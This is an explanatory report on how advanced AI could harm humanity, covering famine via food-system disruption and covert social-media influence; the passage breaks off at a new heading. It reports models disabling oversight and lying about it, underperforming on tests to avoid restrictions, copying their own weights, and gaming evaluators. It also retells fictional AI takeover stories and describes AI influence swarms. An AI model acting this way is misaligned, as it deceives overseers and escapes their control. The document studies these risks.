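# How advanced AI could harm humanity: concrete pathways, and how specific forecasts of them can be

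## The question of how advanced AI could harm humanity

Some AI researchers and company executives believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most or all people, or permanently end human control over the future. The worry is nearly as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the evidence by more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. People who share the worry disagree about how the harm would happen. The possibilities they describe include a collapse of the food supply, engineered diseases, nuclear war, attacks on power grids, secret manipulation of public opinion and weapons not yet invented. Some instead expect people to hand over decisions to machines gradually, without any attack.

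The general public took up the question in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he left two months before his shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

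Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Critics complained that Coxon had not explained how AI would end humanity, and he partly agreed. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as writing that he needed to "work on" this explanation and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". It is difficult partly because the systems that worry him most do not exist yet, and partly because of vocabulary.

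### Basic terms

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software, accounts or machines. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can run programs, send messages or buy things to reach a goal. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two small experiments that show how misalignment can arise in training. In one, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at getting it right. The training rewarded approval, which was a poor stand-in for the truth the researchers wanted. In the other experiment,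 researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training goal was sound in this case, but the agent had learned to go to a place instead of to the coin.

Nobody deliberately gave either system a bad aim. The coin-collector was also harmless. For the same kind of error to cause a catastrophe, it would have to persist in a system with far more ability and far more access to the world. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether today's misbehaviour foreshadows this.

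Misuse and misalignment can also combine. A person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies it whenever humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a company spent one afternoon unable to reliably switch off an agent, that might meet the European definition but fall far short of the stricter one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in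 the research literature, even though a California law now lists loss of control among the incidents that developers should report.

The harm can also take an active or a passive form. In the active form, an AI system works against the people overseeing it. In the passive form, people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they cannot take them back, even if no system resists.

### Disaster, extinction and disempowerment

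An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In the second case, people would survive, possibly in comfort, but permanently lose the ability to decide humanity's future. A disaster that killed a billion people would leave more than seven billion alive, so it would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were followed by one of these outcomes.

Loss of control does not determine which of these outcomes people would face. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives a range of outcomes from dystopia to the "complete marginalization of humanity". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. In a statement reported by Axios that month, he wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment. He described mass death as a possible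 result rather than an expected one, writing that if people lose control, "then most people could die".

Public estimates often don't make clear which outcome they cover. Insiders use p(doom) to mean a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", a different and much vaguer outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. Hubinger's estimate is therefore good evidence of what a senior person close to the work believes, but it is not a measurement and doesn't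 indicate how AI would cause extinction.

### Who would do the killing

People were asking for particulars before Coxon's post. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, had noticed that people kept responding to warnings of extinction with "But how?". Critch and Tsimerman (2025) responded with *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies every way in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. The five classes are killings that no one intended and killings intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. They wrote a short story for each class.

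In the story where no one intends harm, robots gain legal rights and then take over nearly all work and much of politics. People become a minority of consumers and voters. Farmland earns more from solar panels than from crops, so agriculture shrinks, and most people starve in an economy that no longer depends on them.

In the story about states, rival countries put fleets of drones with fixed rules for retaliation in charge of their borders. One violation triggers a counterattack that counts as another violation, and leaders who want to stop the escalation look weak at home. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, robotics companies that can mine and manufacture without outside help end up fighting their own governments. One company releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargain fails.

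The individuals in the fourth story want to wipe out humanity, and they rehearse their attack in a simulated world until the plan works. In the last story, an AI system that runs a social media service tries to ensure its survival by using a robot with a bag of cash to bribe and frighten an employee of another company into copying a more general system for it. The two systems take over the internet and many robots, then win a war with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors entertained until machines can run an economy without people, then dispose of them.

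Critch and Tsimerman classify a case as intentional even when the killers meant to kill only some people. They draw an analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who kills bystanders while murdering a target has murdered the bystanders too. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, although no government in it wanted extinction.

Critch and Tsimerman call the five classes exhaustive, and they are right, because either someone meant to kill or nobody did. But this follows from logic alone and doesn't show that any of the five is likely. The stories have to show that, and some do it better than others. The simulation story works only if the simulated world is so accurate that a plan rehearsed there succeeds in reality, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. The starvation story has robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Critch and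 Tsimerman offer all five as possibilities that people can avoid, and for that purpose a story only has to be coherent.

The scheme is still useful because it includes a case that the usual division into misuse and misalignment misses. In the starvation story, nobody misuses anything, and every robot may be doing exactly what its owner wants. The scheme covers only killing, so it leaves out a future in which people survive but have no power. Critch and Tsimerman also deliberately exclude extinction through falling birth rates.

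### Four levels of specificity

A pathway is a sequence of causes and effects that leads from an AI system's actions, or people's use of it, to large-scale harm. A scenario is one pathway told as a story, with particular actors, events, and often dates. A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, by what means, and what would have to be true for the attempt to succeed.

Some of these commit a forecaster to more than others. The table shows one forecast, loosely based on the drone war, at four levels of specificity. The dates are invented.

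| Level | The forecast | How it could be wrong although the line above is right |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes the death of nearly everyone. | (first line) |
| Kind of means | AI causes the death of nearly everyone through a war between automated armies. | The deaths come from an engineered disease. |
| Actor and target | AI causes the death of nearly everyone through a war between automated armies, which begins when one great power's drones attack a rival's border forces. | The war begins between a company and its own government. |
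| Sequence and dates | Two great powers hand their border drones to AI in 2031. One tightens its rules for retaliation in 2033. In 2034 a patrol strays across the line, that power's drones attack the rival's border forces, and the war between the automated armies kills nearly everyone by the end of 2035. | The same war begins in 2041, or a false alarm sets it off. |

Each line keeps everything in the line above and adds another detail that could prove wrong. Real warnings do not always add details in this order. Coxon's post and Hubinger's estimate each gave an outcome and a deadline but none of the details between them. A deadline makes a forecast easier to check but doesn't show what to guard against. Critch and Tsimerman's five classes specify the kind of actor but not the means, so killings by a state fall in the same class whether it uses drones, germs or hunger.

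When people ask "how, exactly?", they may want an answer at any of the last three levels. Someone who doubts that software can hurt anybody will be satisfied with a kind of means. A government that wants to prevent the harm also needs to know the actor and the target, or to have something close to a threat model. Little research is that detailed. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

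### What present systems can and cannot do

In February 2026, they concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas. This conclusion applies only to the active form of loss of control. They name three conditions that would all have to be met: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity.

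When researchers told AI models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models could often tell a test from real use, and some scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Most of these results come from situations that researchers built to draw out such behaviour, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

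The list of what systems could not do was longer. Agents failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and handled surprises badly. They could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks that cloud computing companies require. Above all, they could not combine deception, planning and self-copying over a long period while people tried to stop them.

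The finding about long tasks is already out of date. At the end of 2025, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could manage had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, half an hour would become more than an hour and a half within a year, and agents in late 2026 are well beyond that.

No newer edition of the Safety Report has replaced the verdict. Bengio's group also publishes shorter Key Updates, but it released the first two in October and November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and seems to have issued none since February. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that capabilities are insufficient, but it cites the Safety Report for this, so it does not independently confirm the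 verdict.

The closest thing to a later assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Panel members examined the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel has mistaken a failure of corporate oversight for a problem with the model.

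The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, partly because the panel sets a lower bar for loss of control than the Safety Report does. The panel counts cases in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents in this case, but the panel does not accept that as proof that they could stop a more capable system. It also does not predict a severe loss of control.

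## Disrupting the food supply

A person misusing an AI system, or an AI system that had escaped human control, could kill people by disrupting the food supply. Almost everyone depends on food that strangers grow, store and transport, and interrupting that work would not require a new weapon or a scientific discovery.

In Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, the food system keeps working but stops serving people who can't pay. The system could also break down in four ways. Automated farms could follow wrong instructions. The software that orders, stores and moves food could fail, or send food to the wrong places. Farms could lose their fuel, fertiliser and electricity. False data could lead governments and traders to misjudge how much food there is and who needs it. These mechanisms differ a lot in how many people they could kill and how soon anyone would notice.

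### How far AI runs farming and food distribution

AI is used more in planning the food supply than in growing food. Food companies use it to forecast demand, rank shipments and track stock. *Replacing Humans With Machines Is Leaving Truckloads of Food To Rot* (Alzuhair, 2026) cites official reviews that found such tools at most stages of the British food system. It gives no figure for how many of these tools' decisions take effect without a person's approval. That figure matters most here, because a bad forecast does much less damage if a manager reads it first than if it triggers an order automatically.

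Indoor farms have gone furthest in automating the growing itself. Vakhnovskyi (2026), which examines whether AI-run greenhouses and indoor farms can make food supplies more secure, uses data from a 2019 competition in which AI controlled five greenhouse compartments of cherry tomatoes and Dutch commercial growers ran a sixth. But at least ten indoor farming companies in the United States and Europe have gone bankrupt, restructured or closed since 2022, and in April 2026 the US Department of Agriculture reported a 40% delinquency rate among such projects. Indoor farms mostly grow salad, herbs, tomatoes and berries, so nobody would starve if they all failed tomorrow.

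### Wrong instructions to automated farms

When software sets a farm's doses of water, fertiliser and herbicide, a false reading or a badly chosen target can lead the machines to apply the wrong dose, so that the plants die or yield little. Asaf Tzachor and colleagues analysed such risks in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. D'Agostino (2022), describing their paper in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains that a system can also do harm while working exactly as designed. It might wear out the soil, for example, if its designers cared only about short-term yields.

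The bad number could come from a programmer's mistake or from a saboteur. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a scenario from the US Department of Homeland Security in which a saboteur feeds false readings to farm machinery during planting. A misaligned system could do the same if hunger served its aims.

Worn-out soil might take years to show, but farmers would notice a dying field within days or weeks. By then it is usually too late to save that crop but not too late to warn other people. Farmers in the northern and southern hemispheres plant about half a year apart, so those in Argentina would hear about a fault that had ruined Iowa's spring planting before they sowed their own fields.

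To cause a famine, a fault would have to reach a large share of the world's grain fields in a single season. One supplier can connect many farms. Kulkarni and colleagues recount that a 2014 attack on a Monsanto server affected about 1,300 farmers who used the company's seed-planting equipment. But the world has hundreds of millions of farms, and small growers run most of them, often in places with poor internet access. Tzachor worried that these growers would miss out on the benefits of AI, but their lack of access would also mostly protect them from such a fault.

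Tzachor also counted about 50 malware and ransomware attacks on food companies over two years, none of them catastrophic. In 2022, before AI agents could do much on their own, he thought this might be because farms had not yet given machines much autonomy. If he was right, catastrophic attacks become more likely as farmers automate.

### Failures in ordering, storage and transport

Food can also rot a few miles from the people who need it if the digital systems that track it fail. Each shipment has a digital record, and without a valid one nobody can release, insure or legally sell the food. Alzuhair describes what might happen if the systems that check these records froze. Drivers would wait at depots with full trucks. Within days, inventory records would stop matching what was on shelves, and after about 72 hours staff would have to intervene manually. Often they couldn't, because companies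 have dropped the paper procedures and stopped training people to use them.

Real attacks give a rough test of that last claim. In late May 2021, a group linked to Russia attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack crippled plants that produce nearly a quarter of American beef, according to D'Agostino, and JBS paid $11 million. Its plants were running again within about four days, and the company said it lost less than one day's production.

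The American distributor United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main supplier of the grocery chain Whole Foods, had a longer outage. It discovered an intrusion on June 5, 2025 and took some of its systems offline, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Its staff went back to slower manual work. "We had to keep products moving, even when our systems were offline," its chief executive said (Distribution Strategy Group, *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025). About six weeks after the discovery, UNFI was back to normal capacity and its deliveries were at or close to their earlier level, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack*.

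UNFI estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales, a little over 1% of its yearly total. The attack also cost it $65 million to $75 million before tax, including $20 million for manual work and dealing with spoilage. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company expected its insurance to cover the recovery. UNFI's staff were able to work manually, which Alzuhair fears many workers can no longer do.

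Attacks on other companies varied in how much they disrupted operations. In 2017 the snack maker Mondelez lost the software that scheduled its deliveries. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the company took weeks to recover and lost around $180 million. Agromart, a Canadian supplier of fertiliser and seed, worked by hand during an attack in May 2020 and stayed open. Several other attacks that Kulkarni and colleagues list were thefts of customers' card details, which did not stop food from moving.

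None of these attacks caused hunger, but the attackers weren't trying to cause it. Criminals want to be paid, so they offer their victims a way to recover. Most of the attacks also hit only one company, so its customers could buy elsewhere and its engineers could call in outside help. The attack on Mondelez was an exception because the malware, NotPetya, spread to many companies around the world. A state that wanted people to starve would hit many distributors at once and offer no way to recover, and a misaligned AI system might do the same. A faulty update installed by many companies could also stop them all at once, though probably for days rather than months.

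Misdirected food shipments are harder to spot than stopped trucks, which people notice within hours. If software sent some towns 10% less food than they needed, the result would look like ordinary shortages, and weeks might pass before anyone compared enough towns to see a pattern.

In 2026 distribution failed on a much larger scale, because of armed conflict rather than software. *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump* (Good, 2026) reports that September grain exports from Ukraine's Greater Odesa ports and Russia's ports on the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, which include some of the world's most important grain ports, fell by more than 93% in a year, from 7.8 million tonnes to below 500,000. Yet *World Food Situation* (FAO, 2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, forecasts that world cereal trade will shrink by only 3.3% over the 2026/27 season,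 with wheat trade falling by 8.6% and maize and rice trade growing.

### Loss of fuel, fertiliser and electricity

Modern harvests depend on supplies that farms cannot make themselves. Tractors run on diesel, factories use natural gas to make nitrogen fertiliser, and electric pumps water many dry fields. Without these supplies, crops would still grow, but harvests would be much smaller.

A mild version of this happened in 2026. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted energy supplies and trade, and FAO (2026) expects world production of nitrogen fertiliser to fall for the year. Fertiliser was least affordable relative to crop prices between April and June. Harvests barely suffered, and FAO expects wheat and maize output to stay above the average of the past five years. Later harvests may suffer more. In December, FAO reported that fuel and fertiliser costs were discouraging farmers from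 planting more wheat for 2027, and that South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10%, partly because of the weather. People notice immediately when fuel stops arriving, but food supplies take months to be affected, which leaves some time to ration what remains.

In the most extreme case, which has never happened, industry stops worldwide. The main estimates for this case come from researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers et al., 2023) assumes that electrical grids fail worldwide and that the production of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides stops with them. It lists coordinated cyberattacks as a possible cause, along with solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and a pandemic that keeps essential workers at home. An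 accidental software fault could hardly do this to every continent, but a hostile state or a misaligned AI system might try. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* warns that more powerful AI could let hackers disrupt infrastructure on a much larger scale than they have so far.

Moersdorf and colleagues studied wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which together provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and fitted a statistical model that relates the yield in each square to its climate and its use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then used the model to estimate yields without the industrial inputs.

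In the first year, farmers ration the fuel and fertiliser they have left, and yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. After that the stocks are gone and the losses reach 35% to 48%. Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* explains that soya beans do best overall because they can take nitrogen from the air. By then people would use their livestock for work and manure, and eat a mostly vegan diet. Some areas in Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75% of their yields. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers already use less fuel and fertiliser.

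The true losses could be larger. The model leaves out improved seed varieties because the researchers had no adequate global data on them, so they think it probably underestimates the damage. It also compares places that already farm with machinery to places that already farm without it, which makes it a poor guide to the first spring after machinery is lost, when people who have only driven tractors would have to plough with cows.

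Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, fed these yields into a model of the food trade. They assumed that each country's exports shrink by the same percentage as its yields, and found that most countries lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. In a separate test, they removed countries from the wheat trade one by one. Removing countries at random weakened the network slowly, but removing 10% to 20% of the most important exporters made it collapse.

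The rule about exports is optimistic. If a country that normally eats two thirds of its harvest and exports the rest lost 30% of the harvest but fed its own people as before, it would have about a tenth of its usual exports left, not the 70% the rule assumes. The model also assumes that ships, ports and payments keep working in a world without electricity. Jehn and colleagues say they did not model such wider disruption, so their estimates of import losses are better read as a minimum.

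### False data and the Great Leap Forward

Wrong harvest estimates can send food to the wrong place even when every tractor and truck works. Governments and traders rely on these estimates, and governments use them to decide how much grain to buy, export or release from reserves. If an estimate is much too high, a country sells grain it will need. It discovers this months later, when its grain stores are empty and the time for planting has passed.

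Something like this happened in China during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialisation that began in 1958. The government merged farms into large communes and pressed local officials for record harvests, praising those who reported huge numbers, while officials who reported honestly risked punishment. It announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real one was about 200 million. It demanded grain from the villages based on inflated figures and exported more of it in 1959, when people were already starving. Between about 16 million and 45 million people had died by 1961, probably more than in any other famine.

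Besides the false reports, a fall in production contributed to the famine. The harvest fell by about 15% in 1959, and further in 1960, partly because the state had moved farmers into steelmaking and construction. But the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine, so production losses alone could not explain it. Death rates were higher in rural regions that grew more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect from a bad harvest. The state had planned to take a larger share from its most productive regions, and it could not adjust when their harvests fell short.

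The local officials had much the same incentive as the AI systems that learned to convince their evaluators instead of getting the answer right. The officials' superiors couldn't see the fields, so they rewarded officials for what they reported. If a ministry used AI agents to manage farms and judged them on the output they reported, the agents might learn to inflate their figures without anyone intending harm. An ordinary error in a widely used forecasting model could also mislead governments. So could a trader who falsified data for profit, or a misaligned system with access to the data and a reason to create a shortage.

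False data is also the hardest of the four problems for national leaders to notice. In China, news of the villagers' hunger had to pass through the same officials who had written the false reports. Governments can now also check satellite photographs of fields, FAO's own forecasts, and grain prices, which jump when buyers can't find grain. These checks would be much less useful if they all came to depend on the same few AI models, because one mistake could then make most of them wrong at once. Prices would probably still reveal a shortage, at least in countries with open markets.

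### How long stocks last, and why distribution fails first

Stored grain can delay a food shortage. As a first estimate, if stocks equal a share S of one year's use and supply falls short of use by a share d every year, the stocks last S/d years. If S is 0.3, they last three years when supply falls short by a tenth, and 0.6 years, or about seven months, when supply halves.

The real S is slightly higher. In November 2026, FAO forecast that world cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season would equal 32.4% of a year's use. With the yield losses that Moersdorf and colleagues estimate, such stocks would last between ten and eighteen months. In the worst case, a 37% loss in the first year would use up the stocks in ten and a half months. In the mildest case, a 15% loss in the first year would leave a little over half of them, and a 35% loss in the second year would use up the rest in six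 months. These estimates assume that people keep feeding grain to animals and making fuel from it, and the stocks would last longer if they stopped.

The calculation wrongly treats the world's grain as one shared store. FAO expects stocks to grow by 1.8%, largely because wheat is accumulating in Russia and Ukraine, where exporters cannot ship it. This failure of distribution has raised S, but a country that normally buys this wheat is worse off than a year ago.

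Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated food stocks separately for each continent in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*. Their figures are about ten years old and assume that people eat little meat and waste little food. The table applies the same calculation to these figures, assuming each continent loses half its supply and shares nothing. The last column gives their estimate of the food each continent could produce per person without industry.

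| Continent | Months of food in storage | Months until it runs out if supply halves | Calories per person per day without industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.7 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Asia | 3.4 | 7 | 2,200 |
| South America | 5.0 | 10 | 3,300 |
| Europe | 6.9 | 14 | 1,300 |
| North America | 9.7 | 19 | 5,500 |
| Oceania | 13.2 | 26 | 7,400 |
| World | 4.1 | 8 | 2,400 |

Africa would run out of food while North America still had enough for another sixteen months. North Americans could send grain, but governments often ban exports when food gets scarce, and families who can afford it buy more than they need. ALLFED points out that famines often happen where there is food but the hungriest people can't get it for financial or political reasons.

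The gap is widest at the local level. If a city has a week's food in its shops and warehouses, S is about 0.02. If no trucks arrive, d is 1 and that food lasts a week, however much grain is stored abroad.

### Famine and extinction

If the world lost a third to a half of its staple harvest year after year, the shortage would be worse than China's. Chinese grain output fell by a little under 30% between 1958 and 1960, and the government could later buy grain abroad. After a worldwide loss, there would be little grain to buy. Hundreds of millions of people could easily die, and billions could die if trade and public order also broke down.

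Killing everyone would be much harder. Cole and colleagues assumed that yields would fall to preindustrial levels, about 60% below today's, which is more pessimistic than the later ALLFED model. They still found that farming could meet 115% of human needs. This is possible because people now waste about 35% of the food they harvest, feed much of the rest to animals and turn some into fuel. In their plan, farmers plough with some of the world's 1.4 billion cattle and plant beans and peas to put nitrogen back into the soil. Wood ash replaces some of the other fertiliser.

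Europe and Africa could not grow enough food this way for everyone who lives there, so Cole and colleagues propose moving 440 million people, mostly to North America, in sailing ships. They deliberately consider only what is technically possible, not economics or politics, and it is hard to imagine any government managing the move. If nobody moved, Europe and Africa would have a terrible famine, but the Americas and Oceania could still grow more than enough for the people who already live there.

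*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) examines almost the opposite disaster, in which all crops die at once and no new ones will grow, but factories keep running. If this happened in September, when American stocks are lowest, the United States could feed itself for 21 to 22 months by rationing everyone to 2,100 calories a day and keeping all edible crops for people. In that time it could probably build enough factories to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, as companies already do to make animal feed. This would use about 16% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity, and cost $530 billion. Indoor crops would not work as a replacement, because the lamps alone would need almost seven times the electricity the country generates.

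Richards sees little room for error in that timetable, and the bacteria do not provide complete nutrition. Most other countries also hold far less food per person. Still, humanity would avoid extinction if even one country survived.

Cole's plan depends on living crops and Richards's on working factories, so an attacker who wanted to starve everyone would have to eliminate both everywhere and prevent their recovery. These estimates are less independent than they may look, because David Denkenberger of ALLFED co-authored Cole's study and both ALLFED models. But Richards, working separately, also found that people could probably replace what they had lost.

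A more serious limitation of all four studies is that none includes an opponent working against the recovery. People can start repairs once a solar storm ends, but a misaligned AI system might sabotage the repairs, falsify the ration lists and strike again at the next harvest. The numbers are reassuring mostly because people have time to adapt, and an opponent could try to deny them that time.

To cause extinction, an attack on the food supply would have to succeed for years, including in places where farming hardly depends on computers. This is the least plausible part of the pathway. Software can lock a warehouse or shut down a fertiliser plant, but it can't stop a family in rural Africa from planting cassava by hand. Stopping such farming everywhere would take soldiers or robots across most of the inhabited world, and an AI system that commanded so many of them would have quicker ways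 to kill people.

Famine is more dangerous when it coincides with another disaster, and ALLFED suggests that a combination of threats may be the greatest threat. For example, a severe pandemic would keep people out of the fields just when they were needed to do the work of machines by hand.

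## Covert manipulation of social media

Changing what people read online could remove obstacles to something that would kill them. An AI system trying to take power, or a person using one to do so, would have to deal with voters, regulators, journalists and rivals, and might find it easier to mislead them than to fight them. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists seven techniques such a system could use, including persuading individuals and gaining wider social influence.

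Covert influence is an attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding the attempt or who is behind it. It is hardest to guard against when no single act looks suspicious. For example, a chatbot might leave a counterargument out of one answer, a feed might show an angry post slightly higher than it otherwise would, or an account posing as a retired nurse might agree with someone. Each act makes some belief or choice slightly more likely. If these small effects add up across millions of people over many months, and nobody notices in the meantime, they could change an election or a law.

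The operator could be a government, a company or a misaligned AI system. It could reduce pressure for regulation by persuading voters that AI is harmless, and turn audiences away from scientists who warn about AI by making it seem that many people consider them frauds. It could build trust in an AI system, so that people might lend it money, accounts or access to a building. It could also stoke hatred between countries or parties, making it harder for them to agree on anything, including rules for AI.

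### Posting through false accounts

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Ten strangers separately reaching the same conclusion is evidence for it, but ten accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than one person's opinion, and readers can't tell the difference.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how AI could covertly manipulate social media on a large scale. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time. A swarm could instead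 study a community, join it, pick up its slang and introduce a message in many wordings, keeping the ones that worked.

A swarm could also attack critics. Thousands of fake accounts could send a scientist abuse that responds to whatever the scientist says. The scientist might leave public life before anyone showed that the accounts were fake. An operator who wanted to block AI regulation might achieve more by silencing a few dozen experts this way than by persuading millions of voters.

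Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, and the best-known campaign from before modern AI gives some reason to doubt them. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency posted propaganda on Twitter through false accounts. About 1% of users saw 70% of it, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. But producing more posts would not solve the main problem of an operation that reaches so few people. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists produce more content but does not help them put it in front of people in a credible way.

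OpenAI's later investigations mostly support him. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a covert campaign about AI policy. People probably working for a Chinese technology company with government clients used ChatGPT to write posts in which supposed Americans complained that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. A related network falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of six categories on a scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI was a target and has an interest in building data centres, so it had reasons to exaggerate the threat, which makes its low rating more believable.

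OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described two campaigns that did better, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five out of six and the Iranian one four, its first ratings that high, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America under an invented director, Mia Clark, and spread fake documents and recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it, so the story had reached officials, but the denial isn't evidence of how many people believed it.

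The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Few readers commented on the articles or shared them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that stories placed in established news outlets reached more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Russians seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. The two most successful campaigns that OpenAI has found therefore relied on methods that predate AI and used AI for some of the office work.

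From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested undisclosed AI accounts on real users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They should not have run the test the way they did. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that they used dozens of accounts, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posted more than a thousand AI-written comments. In different comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

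The researchers never asked the forum's members for consent, deceived them about who was writing, and knew that the forum banned AI-written comments. They defended the study by saying that disclosure would have made it impossible, that the subject was important, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum.

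The team then decided not to publish its results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The episode suggests that AI accounts can pass as people for months, even among experienced debaters, but it is poor evidence that they can change people's minds.

### Private conversation with users

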